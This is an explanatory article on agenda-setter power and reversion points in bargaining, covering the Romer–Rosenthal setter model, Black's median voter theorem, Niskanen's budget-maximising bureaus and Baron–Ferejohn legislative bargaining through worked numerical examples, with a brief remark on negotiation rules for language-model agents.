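# Agenda-setter power and the reversion point in bargaining, from legislatures to AI agents

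## What an agenda setter and a reversion point are

In political science and bargaining theory, an agenda setter is a party that alone decides which proposal the others may accept or reject. The others cannot amend the proposal or make their own. Whether rejecting it benefits them depends on the reversion point, the outcome that takes effect if no proposal passes. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, built the standard model of this situation around local budget referendums, and later authors have applied it to legislatures and many other settings.

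For example, a client offers $1,000 for a day's work that needs both a carpenter and an electrician, and asks the carpenter to propose how to split it. The electrician can accept or reject the split, and if she rejects it, the client hires a different pair. If she has no other work that day, she gets nothing by rejecting the split, so the carpenter can offer her $1 and keep $999. If she has other work that pays $300, she rejects anything less, so the carpenter offers $300 and keeps $700. If the other work pays $600, he keeps $400. The $1,000 and the possible ways to divide it are the same in all three cases, and only what the electrician gets if she says no is different.

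The carpenter is the agenda setter, or setter. The electrician is a responder, a party that can accept or reject a proposal but cannot make one at that stage. The carpenter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, meaning that no further offer follows if she rejects it. At the reversion point, the client has gone elsewhere and both tradespeople do whatever other work they have. What each earns from that work is their fallback payoff. The surplus is the total gain from an agreement over the parties' fallback payoffs. If the job pays V and the fallback payoffs are d_S for the setter and d_R for the responder, the surplus is V − d_S − d_R. The setter offers d_R and keeps V − d_R, which equals his own fallback payoff plus the whole surplus. If the job pays $1,000 and other work would pay him $200 and her $300, the surplus is $500 and he ends up with $700. His own $200 doesn't affect the offer, only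 whether he wants a deal. If the two fallback payoffs add up to more than $1,000, no split suits both.

Strictly, the carpenter doesn't need to add the dollar. In the lecture notes *ECO2030*, Osborne (2018) considers a pie of size 1 with fallback payoffs of zero. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium (a set of plans from which nobody gains by departing at any stage of the game) is for the proposer to offer nothing and the responder to accept every offer. That the responder accepts an offer of zero is a convention about ties, since she gets zero either way. Romer and Rosenthal likewise assume that an indifferent voter votes yes, and call the assumption arbitrary and unimportant because a penny more would break the tie. A more serious assumption is that the responder cares only about her own payoff, since many people would refuse a dollar out of a thousand.

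The carpenter's advantage also depends on his being the only one who may propose. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, study bargaining as in a street market, where a party that rejects an offer makes the next one and talks can go on indefinitely. Suppose both sides have fallback payoffs of zero and are equally impatient, so that a dollar agreed one round later is worth only δ dollars now. The party that makes the first offer then gets a share of 1/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.9 that is about $526 of the $1,000, and the split approaches half and half as the gap between offers shrinks. Binmore and colleagues leave one-sided procedures out of their survey because such models "assign all the bargaining power to the party who makes the offers". They also doubt that bargainers can make an offer final just by announcing that it is their last, because the other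 side can ignore the announcement unless walking away would be in the bargainer's interest. In the example, the client's deadline makes the carpenter's offer final. Without an outside rule like that, the electrician could make a counteroffer.

When there are several responders, the acceptance rule specifies how many of them, or which ones, must say yes for a proposal to pass. It may require a simple majority, all but one, or everyone, and it determines whose fallback payoffs the setter must consider.

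### The median voter as a benchmark

Many collective decisions set the level of something, such as a budget or a tax rate, so the possible policies lie on a line. A party's ideal point is the policy it likes best. Its preferences are single-peaked if it likes policies less and less as they move away from that point in either direction. As Rosenthal explains in *The Setter Model* (1990), a curve of such preferences rises to a single peak at the ideal point and then falls. The curve can be steeper on one side than the other.

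The condition is mild but can fail. Romer and Rosenthal expect it to hold for school budgets where there are few private or parochial alternatives. Where private schools are common, a household might like a generous public school best and a very cheap one second, because it could pay for a private school instead and at least save on taxes. It would like a mediocre public school at a middling tax least, so its curve would have two peaks.

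Suppose the five members of a residents' association vote on the yearly maintenance budget, and any member may propose any figure. Their ideal points are $20,000, $35,000, $50,000, $70,000 and $90,000. The $50,000 member is the median voter because two members want less and two want more. The three members with ideal points at or below $50,000 prefer it to any higher figure, since they like a budget less the further it rises above their ideal point. Similarly, the three with ideal points at or above $50,000 prefer it to any lower figure. So $50,000 beats every rival by at least three votes to two. If one member proposes $80,000, another can defeat it with $65,000, which then loses to $50,000, and the process stops there.

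The economist Duncan Black published the general result in 1948. As Vlek's lecture slides *Duncan Black* describe it, a committee puts each motion against every other and adopts the one, if any, that wins a simple majority against each of the rest. At most one motion can do that, and with single-peaked preferences it is the median member's favorite. Competition for office should produce the same result. If two candidates compete by promising a level of spending, each does best to promise the median voter's ideal, because a candidate who promises anything else loses to one who does.

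Black's theorem takes the list of motions as given. Black wrote that he did "not inquire into the genesis of the motions", as quoted in an online forum comment, *Original median voter theorem paper, Duncan Black in 1948*. Romer and Rosenthal start from this omission. If one party has a monopoly over what goes to the vote, nobody can propose $50,000 as a rival to the setter's figure, so the median voter can only choose between the setter's figure and the reversion point.

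This is why the median voter's ideal point serves as the benchmark for setter power. If a manager with the sole right to propose gets the association to approve $80,000, control of the agenda has moved the outcome by $30,000. Under open competition, the median is enough to predict the result. Rosenthal points out that predicting it under a setter also requires knowing the setter's preferences, the rules of the procedure, whether voters look ahead, and what each participant knows.

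Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that the median result does not extend to choices that differ in more than one dimension, such as dividing money among three or more people. Suppose three people divide $100 by majority vote. A division of 50, 50 and 0 loses to 60, 0 and 40, which the first and third person prefer. That loses to 0, 20 and 80, which the second and third prefer, and that loses to 50, 50 and 0 again. If anyone can propose, some other division can always beat the current one. Caplin and Nalebuff show that, under certain conditions on how preferences are spread, no alternative can beat the mean voter's favourite if a challenger needs 64% of the votes. But a simple majority vote over shares of money has no median outcome, so measuring the setter's power requires comparing the setter's share with what the same party would get if others could propose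 too. A sole proposer does end the cycle, which Romer and Rosenthal count in favour of controlled agendas.

### Three meanings of "status quo"

Romer and Rosenthal call the outcome after a rejection the status quo, and many authors follow them. The term can be confusing because it ordinarily means the present state of affairs, and in writing on negotiation it can come close to meaning a party's best alternative elsewhere. In a school referendum, these three meanings might refer respectively to the budget the law prescribes after a failed vote, this year's budget, and a nearby private school.

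The legal default is often the status quo. If a bill to amend a criminal code fails, the old code stays in force. Formal models of legislatures commonly assume this too. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), each proposal faces a majority vote against a default, which stays the same if the proposal fails.

In many Oregon school districts in the 1970s, the reversion point differed from the status quo. A district could levy a certain amount without asking the voters, and needed their approval for anything above it. In Romer and Rosenthal's simplified account, that amount was a base tied to the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6% for every year since. A base of $1,000 would have grown to about $37,000 by 1978. Many districts had a low base, and in many cases the amount was zero. A voter in such a district who thought the board's proposal too high, but would have been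 content with last year's budget, could not get that budget by voting no. Romer and Rosenthal add that the law generally fixes the reversion point and the setter does not control it.

American budgets are a starker case. Louk and Gamage (2015), in *Preventing Government Shutdowns*, observe that when most legislation fails, the prior law remains in effect, but when a new budget fails at the federal level or in most states, the government shuts down. They prefer to say that budgets have no meaningful default, though they concede in a footnote that one could equally call the shutdown the default. The second description is more useful for analyzing setter power, because a shutdown is what happens if the budget is rejected, and that makes it the reversion point even if nobody wants it or planned for it. Different parts of one budget can also have different reversion points. Bowen, Chen and colleagues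 (2016), in *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions*, distinguish mandatory spending, which continues until the law is changed, from discretionary spending, which falls to zero without a new agreement.

Rejecting a proposal may not preserve the present situation, even when the old law stays in force. *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025) adds a second dimension to the setter model, the quality of a policy, which drops by a random amount each period unless new legislation restores it. For example, a copyright statute written before language models existed suits the world less well over time, even though its wording stays the same. A legislator who rejects an update therefore gets the old position on the left–right line with a lower quality, which can make her accept a position she would otherwise have refused. The paper's sharpest illustration is Brexit.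 Once Britain had given formal notice of leaving the European Union, it was due to leave after two years, even if there was no agreement. The Hansard Society, a British research body on parliament, noted at the time that voting down most international agreements preserves the status quo, but voting down the withdrawal deal would not.

Negotiation manuals call a party's best alternative elsewhere its BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". Whether the BATNA counts as the party's fallback payoff depends on the bargaining procedure. *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* (Wickelgren, 2004) gives the example of a house sale. The seller can keep living in the house while she bargains with a buyer, and this benefit is an inside option. An offer from another buyer is an outside option, because she can take it only by ending the talks.

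The difference can be large. Suppose the electrician again has $300 of other work, the carpenter has a fallback payoff of zero, and they exchange offers freely and with equal patience. If she can take the other work only by walking out, the $300 has no effect and she gets about $500, because a threat to give up $500 for $300 is not believable. If she can instead earn the equivalent of $300 while the talks continue, they split the remaining $700 and she gets about $650. If the carpenter makes a single final offer, as in the original example, she gets exactly $300. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the claim about walking out with human subjects. The prediction that an outside option has no effect unless the bargainer would really take it did well against the conventional method, which treats the option as a disagreement payoff and splits the rest.

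A take-it-or-leave-it offer removes this complication. Rejecting it ends the talks, so a responder who says no goes elsewhere, and her fallback payoff is the best she can then get from any source. In a referendum, the legal default is the same for everyone, but it is worth more to a parent who can afford private school than to one who cannot. The status quo matters only to the extent that a rejection would preserve it.

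Language-model agents act for a person or organisation by sending messages, offers or votes. They negotiate under rules written into software, often by people who don't treat those rules as choices about power. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, adapted an earlier framework in which one party opens the talks and also picks the final deal. In the new version, five parties take turns to propose, and a deal passes once all but one accept it. If none passes within the round limit, each party receives its own private threshold value. They made the change so that trust could carry over from one game to the next, but it also meant that no single party picked the final deal. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) describes a message exchange for personal agents in which an initiator calls for offers by a deadline. A policy setting determines whether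 the initiator takes the first valid offer or waits for all of them, and the paper compares the settings on speed, robustness and fairness. In the supply-chain experiments in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), two agents alternate offers for at most ten rounds, after which both get zero. If talks reach round ten, the agent proposing then is in the same position as the carpenter facing a responder with nothing else on that day, because the other agent gets zero by refusing.

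## The Romer–Rosenthal model step by step

Romer and Rosenthal took their setter's goal from the economist William Niskanen, who blamed oversized government on the way bureaus ask for money. Niskanen defines a bureau as a nonprofit organisation that is funded mainly by a grant from a sponsor, such as a legislature, and in which nobody may legally keep the difference between revenue and cost (a definition Sandler repeats in *Bureaucracy and Public Economics*). Since the head of a bureau can't take a profit, Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumes that he seeks the largest total budget, because his salary, power, reputation and patronage all grow with it.

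A shop sets a price and lets customers decide how much to buy, but a bureau also offers its sponsor a year's output for a year's budget, all or nothing. It can therefore ask for as much as the sponsor would pay rather than go without. In Niskanen's numerical example, a competitive industry would supply 100 units of a service for 10,000 and leave consumers with 5,000 of value beyond what they paid. A bureau with the same demand and costs supplies about 167 units for 19,444, which is exactly what those units are worth to consumers, so they are no better off than with no service.

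Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, found it odd that the legislature in Niskanen's model simply reveals the most it would pay for each level of output and lets the bureau choose. Niskanen's justification was that a committee keen on the service proposes a single budget to the full legislature, which accepts anything it likes slightly better than nothing. His argument therefore relies on an agenda setter and a reversion point of zero. Romer and Rosenthal made both explicit and asked what happens when the reversion point is not zero.

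### The solution on a line

The residents' association from earlier has five members, whose ideal points are $20,000, $35,000, $50,000, $70,000 and $90,000. Here, only a manager can propose the yearly maintenance budget. The manager has no vote and would like to spend $90,000. The association's rules set a reversion level, q, which becomes the budget if the members reject the proposal. The manager knows what each member wants and puts one figure, x, to a majority vote. Because there is only one vote, between x and q, no member can gain by voting against the option she prefers, so the manager can work out in advance which figures would pass.

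Assume that losses are symmetric, so a budget $10,000 too high is as bad for a member as one $10,000 too low. Each member then votes for whichever of x and q is closer to her ideal point. If x is above q, members with ideal points above the halfway mark, (x + q)/2, vote for x, and those below it vote for q. At least half the members have ideal points at or above the median, m, so x passes as long as the halfway mark is no higher than m. This means x can be at most 2m − q, which is as far above the median as q is below it. If q is above the median, the same reasoning shows that every x from 2m − q up to q passes.

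The setter picks the figure closest to its own ideal point, S, from those that would pass. When S is above m, there are three cases:

- If q is below m, the setter proposes S or 2m − q, whichever is smaller.
- If q is between m and S, nothing changes. The setter would like to go higher, but a majority would not, and the setter has no wish to go lower.
- If q is above S, the setter proposes S, and the median voter gladly accepts the cut.

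In the association, m is $50,000 and S is $90,000. The table gives the result for six reversion levels, in thousands of dollars.

| Reversion | Budgets the median member accepts | Outcome | Her distance from her ideal if the proposal fails | Her distance at the outcome | Manager's distance from his ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
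| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 only | 50 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 95 | 5 to 95 | 90 | 45 | 40 | 0 |

For any reversion from $10,000 to $90,000, the median member gets exactly her fallback payoff. If the reversion is below $50,000 in that range, the manager raises the budget until she is indifferent between it and the reversion. If it is above $50,000, the reversion stays in place. She does better than her fallback payoff only when the reversion is below $10,000 or above $90,000. With a reversion of zero, she would accept a budget as high as $100,000, but the manager wants only $90,000, which leaves her better off than a budget of zero would. With a reversion of $95,000, the manager and all five members prefer cutting the budget to $90,000.

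The manager gets his ideal budget when the reversion is at or below $10,000. As the reversion rises from there to $50,000, rejection becomes less bad for the median member, so each extra dollar of reversion lowers the budget the manager can get by a dollar. Past $50,000, the median member would like a lower budget than the reversion, but only the manager can propose one, and he won't. The reversion therefore stands, and each extra dollar of it raises spending by a dollar until he again gets his ideal $90,000. In the carpenter's case, a better fallback for the electrician always cost the carpenter money, because they disagreed about every dollar. Here the manager and the median member agree about some changes, and the manager benefits from a reversion she dislikes, whether it is too low or too high for her.

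Lupia (2004), in *A bridge from extensive form games to spatial models*, teaches the model as a test of the hypothesis that control of the agenda gives unlimited power. The $50,000 row is the clearest counterexample, because the manager still has a monopoly over proposals but can't change the budget.

The formula works the same way when the responder is one person with a veto. The lecture slides *Pivotal Politics* put a president at 4 on a policy line and the median legislator, who proposes bills, at 10. If the existing policy is at 0, the legislator can move it to 8, and if it is at 2, she can move it to 6. A policy at 7 stays where it is, and one at 12 moves to 10. The slides also describe work by Bonneau and colleagues that applies the model to the US Supreme Court, with the justice who writes the opinion as setter and the median justice as responder. That version fitted the justices'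 votes much better than one in which the median justice gets the outcome she prefers.

Squintani points out in *Models of Elections* that a setter to the right of the median in this model moves policy further to the right than to the left. In the association, the manager can raise a budget from zero to $90,000, but any cut he proposes is to $90,000.

Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2019), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, set the reversion at 0 and the proposer's ideal point at 1. The proposer offers 2v to a responder whose ideal point v is between 0 and ½, and offers 1 to a responder with a higher v. The paper describes the proposer as extracting all the surplus, which is a little loose for the second group. The proposer gets his ideal outcome there, but the responder can gain a lot too. A responder at 0.8, for example, is 0.2 away from the outcome and would have been 0.8 away from the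 reversion.

### A setter who always wants more

In the main version of Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter has no ideal point and always prefers more spending. They have in mind someone like a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that the district needs better schools, or may enjoy running a large agency. They argue that an elected board may be no more careful about voters' wishes, because running for it takes time and money and so may attract mainly people who care a lot about the service.

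A manager of this kind would propose $100,000 at a reversion of zero and would leave a reversion of $95,000 or $200,000 unchanged. The median member would then get exactly her fallback payoff at every reversion level. For reversions between $10,000 and $90,000, the two kinds of manager propose the same budget. Romer and Rosenthal consider a setter from the group with the highest ideal point and find that the change only caps the solution. If such a setter could pass a budget above its ideal point, it could also pass the ideal point itself, so it proposes the ideal point.

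### Why a worse default raises the budget

The formula 2m − q assumes symmetric losses. Romer and Rosenthal's two propositions do not rely on that assumption, so they give only the direction in which the approved budget moves.

Under Proposition 1, if one reversion point is better than another for at least one voter and worse for none, the budget approved under the better reversion can't be higher than the one approved under the worse reversion. Any budget that passes against the better reversion would also pass against the worse one, because everyone who voted for it would prefer it to the worse reversion too. The setter can therefore get at least as large a budget under the worse reversion. The proposition requires that, in each case, some budget larger than the reversion would pass. Otherwise the setter keeps the reversion, as the manager does at $70,000.

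A reversion is worse here when voters like it less, regardless of how much spending it involves. Suppose a school district loses a state grant whenever its budget fails, so that residents pay the same taxes for less schooling. Every voter who cares about schools is worse off at that reversion than at one where the grant continues. By Proposition 1, the threat of losing the grant can raise the approved budget but can't lower it.

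Usually, though, voters disagree about which reversion is worse. If the association lowers its reversion from $40,000 to $20,000, the member with an ideal point of $20,000 is pleased, but most others are not. Proposition 2 covers this case, assuming that the reversion and the proposals use the same tax rules and that both reversions are below the median ideal point. The approved budget is then at least as high under the lower reversion as under the higher one.

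Lowering the reversion from $40,000 to $20,000 loses the manager no votes for a proposal of $60,000. With single-peaked preferences, any member who prefers $60,000 to $40,000 must have an ideal point above $40,000, since otherwise she would like $60,000 less. A reversion of $20,000 is further below her ideal point, so she likes it less than $40,000 and still votes for $60,000. The member who welcomed the lower reversion was already going to vote against $60,000. The manager can therefore look for a higher figure that still passes, which with symmetric losses is $80,000.

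If the median member minded overspending more than underspending, the highest budget she would accept over $20,000 would be less than $80,000, but the direction of the effect would be the same. Romer and Rosenthal also extend Proposition 2 to reversions with their own tax rules. The extension requires that voters pay no more tax at the lower reversion than they would for a proposal of the same size, and that moving from the lower reversion to the higher one raise their tax by no more than the same increase in spending would under the proposal's tax rules.

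### The bridge example

In the association, the median member's vote decides every contested proposal. Niskanen and others expected the middle group to be decisive in general, but Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example shows that this can be false when the voters' curves have different shapes.

A highway department wants to replace an old bridge and asks three voters to approve the cost. Building the new bridge means destroying the old one, so the old bridge is the reversion, and its quality determines how much the voters lose by approving the new one. Romer and Rosenthal make the argument with curves, but numbers are easier to follow. Suppose the voters' ideal costs are $4 million, $6 million and $8 million, and each voter gets 10 units of benefit, net of taxes, from a bridge at his ideal cost. For each $1 million that the cost differs from his ideal, the low-demand voter loses 1 unit, the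 middle voter 2 and the high-demand voter 5. The old bridge is worth the same to all three. The costs in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Value of the old bridge | Low-demand voter accepts | Middle voter accepts | High-demand voter accepts | Highest cost that gets two votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 14 | 1 to 11 | 6 to 10 | 11 |
| 4 | up to 10 | 3 to 9 | 6.8 to 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 2 to 6 | 5 to 7 | 7.6 to 8.4 | 6 |
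| 9 | 3 to 5 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 7.8 to 8.2 | none |

If the old bridge is worthless, the middle voter sets the limit at $11 million. If it is worth 4, the department does better by winning the other two voters instead, and the high-demand voter sets the limit at $9.2 million. If it is worth 8, the low-demand voter sets the limit at $6 million. In Romer and Rosenthal's own diagram, as the old bridge improves, the decisive voter is first the middle one, then the low-demand, the high-demand, the middle and finally the low-demand voter. A department in this position has to know the shape of every voter's preferences, because finding the median voter and making him indifferent is not enough.

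At $11 million and at $9.2 million, all three voters, including the one who wants the most expensive bridge, would rather have a cheaper new bridge. They can't get it because only the agenda setter may propose one. When the old bridge is worth 9, each voter would still like some new bridge, but no single design gets two votes, so the old bridge stays.

In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the value of the old bridge affects whether a new one is worth building, but not the best size for the new one if it is built. When the highway department controls the agenda, however, a worse old bridge leads to a more expensive new one.

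Under open competition, the voters could cycle indefinitely among three options if the old bridge is worth 8.5. Two voters prefer the old bridge to a $6 million one, two prefer a $6 million bridge to a $5.4 million one, and two prefer a $5.4 million bridge to the old one. Each voter has single-peaked preferences over the cost of a new bridge, but Black's theorem no longer applies because keeping the old bridge is an extra option that doesn't lie on that cost scale.

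### Taxes without consent and budgets from zero

Romer and Rosenthal conclude that requiring voters to approve every dollar of tax can weaken control over spending, though it sounds like the strictest control. If no tax is legal without a vote, a failed vote means no tax and so no service. The setter can use that prospect to get voters to approve a high budget.

Suppose the association's rules require a vote for any maintenance charge. The reversion is zero, and the manager gets $90,000. Now suppose the rules let him collect $40,000 without a vote. The reversion rises to $40,000, and the most he can get approved is $60,000. Four of the five members end up closer to their ideal points, and only the member who wanted $90,000 loses. Those four gain because the members can now refuse his proposal and still have the lights repaired.

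The gain depends on the size of the charge. At $50,000 the members get the median budget, but a manager who could collect $70,000 without a vote would do so, and at $90,000 the members would be no better off than before. To choose the amount well, whoever writes the rule needs to know roughly what the median member wants. In 1987, Oregon raised its school reversions to at least the previous year's spending, and Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited the setter's threat.

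Romer and Rosenthal give a similar warning about zero-base budgeting, which was before the US Congress when they wrote. A 1976 bill would have required Congress to reauthorise programmes at least every five years and to review them from a base of zero. Its supporters wanted to end outdated programmes. Most critics shared that aim but worried about the amount of reviewing and about leaving national defence or the federal courts without a budget in the meantime. Romer and Rosenthal add that, for programmes a majority wants to keep, a zero base may strengthen the agencies. For example, Congress may want to spend 50 on a programme that already costs 50, while the agency wants 90. If the old budget continues by default, the agency can't get an increase, but if the default is zero, it can get the full 90.

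They present this as a suggestion that goes beyond their formal model, and it depends on the agencies keeping control of the proposals. They worry that Congress would be too swamped with reviews, or with crises such as Vietnam or Watergate, to examine each request properly. Much of the danger would go away if a committee examined the requests and could change them.

Miller and Moe, criticizing Niskanen, observe that congressional committees, rather than bureaus, put budgets to the vote, and that research on budgeting had stressed how frugal the appropriations committees were. If the setter is frugal, a zero default lowers spending instead of raising it. A committee that wants to spend 10 could get 10 approved, because a legislature that wants 50 still prefers 10 to nothing. The argument that zero-base budgeting raises spending therefore depends on the assumption that the setter wants to spend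 more than the majority does. In either case, a very bad default increases the proposer's power, and the budget goes up or down according to what the proposer wants.

### The assumptions that matter

Rosenthal later wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Some of its assumptions matter little. The propositions hold without symmetric losses, and giving the setter an ideal point changes the result only at the extremes. The setter's advantage depends much more on the assumptions of a single offer, full information, no rival proposer and a fixed reversion.

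With a single offer, a member who rejects $80,000 gets the reversion for certain. If the manager could make another offer, the member might reject $80,000 and hold out for $60,000. Duggan and Ma (2017), in *Extreme Agenda Setting Power in Dynamic Bargaining Games*, report earlier results in which, on a line, the outcome is the same as with one offer even if the same setter can keep making offers until one passes. Later votes matter more when each proposal that passes becomes the new default. Under the conditions in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, the setter then gets her favourite outcome from any starting point.

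A setter with full information can find the exact point at which the decisive voter is indifferent. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) explain in *If at First You Don't Succeed* that every proposal should then pass, and that a budget maximiser's proposals should pass with a yes vote very close to 50%. Real setters sometimes lose votes, so they must be missing something about the voters' preferences or about who will turn out. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023) say that many applications need to relax the assumptions of full information and a single offer. A setter who is unsure what the other side will accept has to weigh a higher proposal against the risk of rejection, and Kartik and colleagues find that he may do best to let the responder choose from a range of policies.

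The median budget stays off the ballot because no rival can propose it. Romer and Rosenthal compare this lack of rivals to barriers that keep new firms out of a market. Voters who want less spending have a good reason to break the setter's monopoly, but organising them may be expensive. Romer and Rosenthal leave open whether competition for the setter's position would bring the budget all the way to the median or leave the setter with some power.

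Finally, the setter must take the reversion as given. A manager who could choose it would pick any amount up to $10,000 or any amount from $90,000 up, since all of these get him his ideal budget. Suppose the association's rules keep last year's $50,000 in place after a failed vote, so he can't get an increase. If he could instead commit to stopping all maintenance after a failed vote, and the members believed him, they would pass a proposal of $90,000.

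## Dividing a surplus among parties with different fallback payoffs

All members of the residents' association live with the same budget, so the manager can't change the outcome for one member without changing it for the rest. A setter who is dividing money can propose giving some to one party and none to another, and can therefore choose whose acceptance to pay for.

Suppose a setter and two responders, A and B, can share 100 if a proposal passes. If it fails, the setter gets 10, A gets 10 and B gets 30. The setter makes one final offer, so each responder accepts if offered at least its fallback payoff. The setter secures as many acceptances as the rule requires by giving the responders with the lowest fallback payoffs exactly those amounts. It gives any other responders nothing and keeps the rest. If the rule requires one acceptance, the setter gives A 10 and B nothing, and keeps 90. If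 the rule requires both, it gives A 10 and B 30, and keeps 60.

If the rule requires k acceptances and the k lowest fallback payoffs among the responders add up to C, the setter keeps V − C out of a total of V. It makes the offer only if V − C is at least its own fallback payoff.

The surplus here is 50. When both responders must accept, the setter gets its fallback payoff of 10 plus the whole surplus, as the carpenter did. When only one must accept, the setter takes another 30 from B, who would have received it if the proposal had failed.

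This assumes that a deal ends B's fallback along with everyone else's. If the 30 is pay for other work that B can still do, B loses nothing by being excluded. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, give bankruptcy as a case where the fallback disappears. Under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, a qualified majority of creditors can accept a plan to reorganise a business. If attempts at a plan keep failing, the court may liquidate the business and pay the creditors in order of legal priority. A creditor with high priority therefore has a good fallback but loses it if the others pass a plan. Chapter 11 contains further constraints that may prevent this.

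The next table changes B's fallback payoff and leaves everything else in the example alone.

| B's fallback | Setter's payoff, one acceptance enough | B's payoff | Setter's payoff, both needed | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| 5 | 95 | 5 | 85 | 5 |
| 9 | 91 | 9 | 81 | 9 |
| 30 | 90 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| 60 | 90 | 0 | 30 | 60 |
| 85 | 90 | 0 | 10 (no deal) | 85 (no deal) |

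A better fallback always helps B when the setter needs B's consent. If one acceptance is enough, it helps only until B's fallback exceeds A's. Under that rule, B gets 9 with a fallback of 9 but nothing with a fallback of 30, because the setter wins A's vote instead. With a fallback of 30, B would promise in advance to accept 9, but the setter has no reason to believe the promise, since B could vote no and collect 30 if the setter relied on B's vote.

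In the last row, the fallback payoffs add up to 105, more than there is to share. If both responders must accept, no deal passes. If one is enough, the setter still gives A 10 and keeps 90, and the three parties together end up 5 worse off than they would be without a deal.

### When a rejection brings another proposer

After a proposal fails, committees often consider another, which may come from a different member. Baron and Ferejohn (1989) built the standard model of this in *Bargaining in Legislatures*. An odd number of members, n, divide a pie of size 1 by simple majority. One member, drawn at random with equal chances for all, makes a proposal, and the members vote on it without amendments. If it fails, there is a new draw. Nobody gets anything until a proposal passes, so every fallback payoff is zero. As in the street-market bargaining described earlier, a share agreed one round later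 is worth only δ times as much as the same share agreed now, and δ is higher for more patient members.

The study notes *Baron Ferejohn (1989)* (2016) begin with a version that has only two rounds. A rejection in the last round leaves everyone with nothing, so whoever proposes then keeps the whole pie. Before the draw, each member has a 1/n chance of being that person, and the last round is therefore worth 1/n to each of them. Seen from the first round, it is worth δ/n. A member who gets at least δ/n in the first round accepts. The proposer has its own vote and needs (n − 1)/2 others, so it pays out δ(n − 1)/(2n) and keeps

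1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n).

The answer is the same with no limit on the number of rounds, as long as members behave the same way in every round regardless of what happened before (a stationary equilibrium). The first proposal passes and divides the whole pie, and the members are all alike, so each expects 1/n of the pie before the proposer is drawn. The proposer therefore again has to offer δ/n for a vote. With three members, a pie of 100 and δ = 0.9, the proposer gives one partner 30 and keeps 70. Each member proposes a third of the time and is the partner a third of the time, so the expected payoff is 33.3, a third of the pie.

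| δ | Three parties: proposer | Its one partner | Five parties: proposer | Each of its two partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 64 | 18 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 60 | 20 |

In the top row, members place no value on future payoffs, so the offer is effectively final. In the lower rows, their fallback payoff is still zero, but they can hold out for more because they may get to make the next proposal if this one is rejected. Their effective fallback is the expected value of continuing to bargain. As the legislature grows, the proposer's share approaches 1 − δ/2, so it never falls below half.

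If a proposal needs q votes, including the proposer's own, the proposer keeps 1 − (q − 1)δ/n of the surplus, according to the general formula in the survey *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020). With three perfectly patient parties (n = 3, δ = 1), the proposer keeps 66.7% if it needs one other vote and 33.3% if it needs both. When parties are perfectly patient, the proposer therefore gets more than an equal share only if it can leave someone out.

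Without the assumption that members ignore the past, any division of the pie can be an equilibrium if there are at least five members and δ is above (n + 2)/(2(n − 1)), which is 0.875 for five members. The members can sustain a chosen division by voting down anything else and having the next proposer give nothing to whoever departed from it. This requires them to remember every earlier round, which the study notes describe as unrealistic if new members keep arriving.

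Baron and Ferejohn also consider an open rule, under which the next member drawn can either send the proposal to a vote or offer a rival to it. A proposer then has a reason to give shares to more partners than it needs, because any member left out may get to offer a rival. They concluded that an open rule leads to more equal divisions and some delay. Britz and Gersbach reanalyse the open rule in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* (2026) and find that delays tend to be longer, and divisions less equal, than the 1989 paper predicted.

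### Unequal fallbacks when talks can continue

Miller and colleagues put different fallback payoffs back into this model. In their version, δ is now the probability that a failed proposal leads to another round. Otherwise the talks break down and each party gets its fallback payoff. The least a party will accept for its vote is δ times what it expects from a new round, plus 1 − δ times its fallback payoff.

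This variant of the earlier example keeps the fallbacks of 10, 10 and 30, but the setter, S, no longer has a monopoly on proposals. Each of the three parties is equally likely to propose, and talks continue after a rejection with probability 2/3.

If everyone must accept, each party expects its fallback payoff plus an equal share of the surplus. That is 26.7 for S, 26.7 for A and 46.7 for B. These averages do not depend on δ, although the proposer's advantage in any one round does. When S proposes, it has to give A 21.1 and B 41.1 and keeps 37.8, compared with the 60 it kept as a setter with one final offer.

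If a proposal needs only one other party's acceptance, the formulas give expected payoffs of 36.7 each for S and A and 26.7 for B. B now expects less than the other two, and less than the 30 it would get if the talks broke down at once. S and A still choose B as a partner about one time in seven. If they never did, B would expect so little from the next round that it would accept as little as 25.8, compared with 28.8 for S or A, and proposers would then prefer B. In equilibrium, the least each party would accept is 27.8.

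With a bigger gap, the others stop choosing B altogether. Miller and colleagues calculate that with fallbacks of 0, 0 and 60, and the same δ, a proposer must offer 37 for the third party's vote but only 25 for either of the others'. The third party then gets something only when it proposes.

| Fallback payoffs | Expected payoffs, one other acceptance enough | Expected payoffs, both needed |
|---|---|---|
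| 20, 20, 20 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 |
| 0, 20, 40 | 43, 34, 24 | 13, 33, 53 |
| 0, 0, 60 | 38, 38, 25 | 13, 13, 73 |

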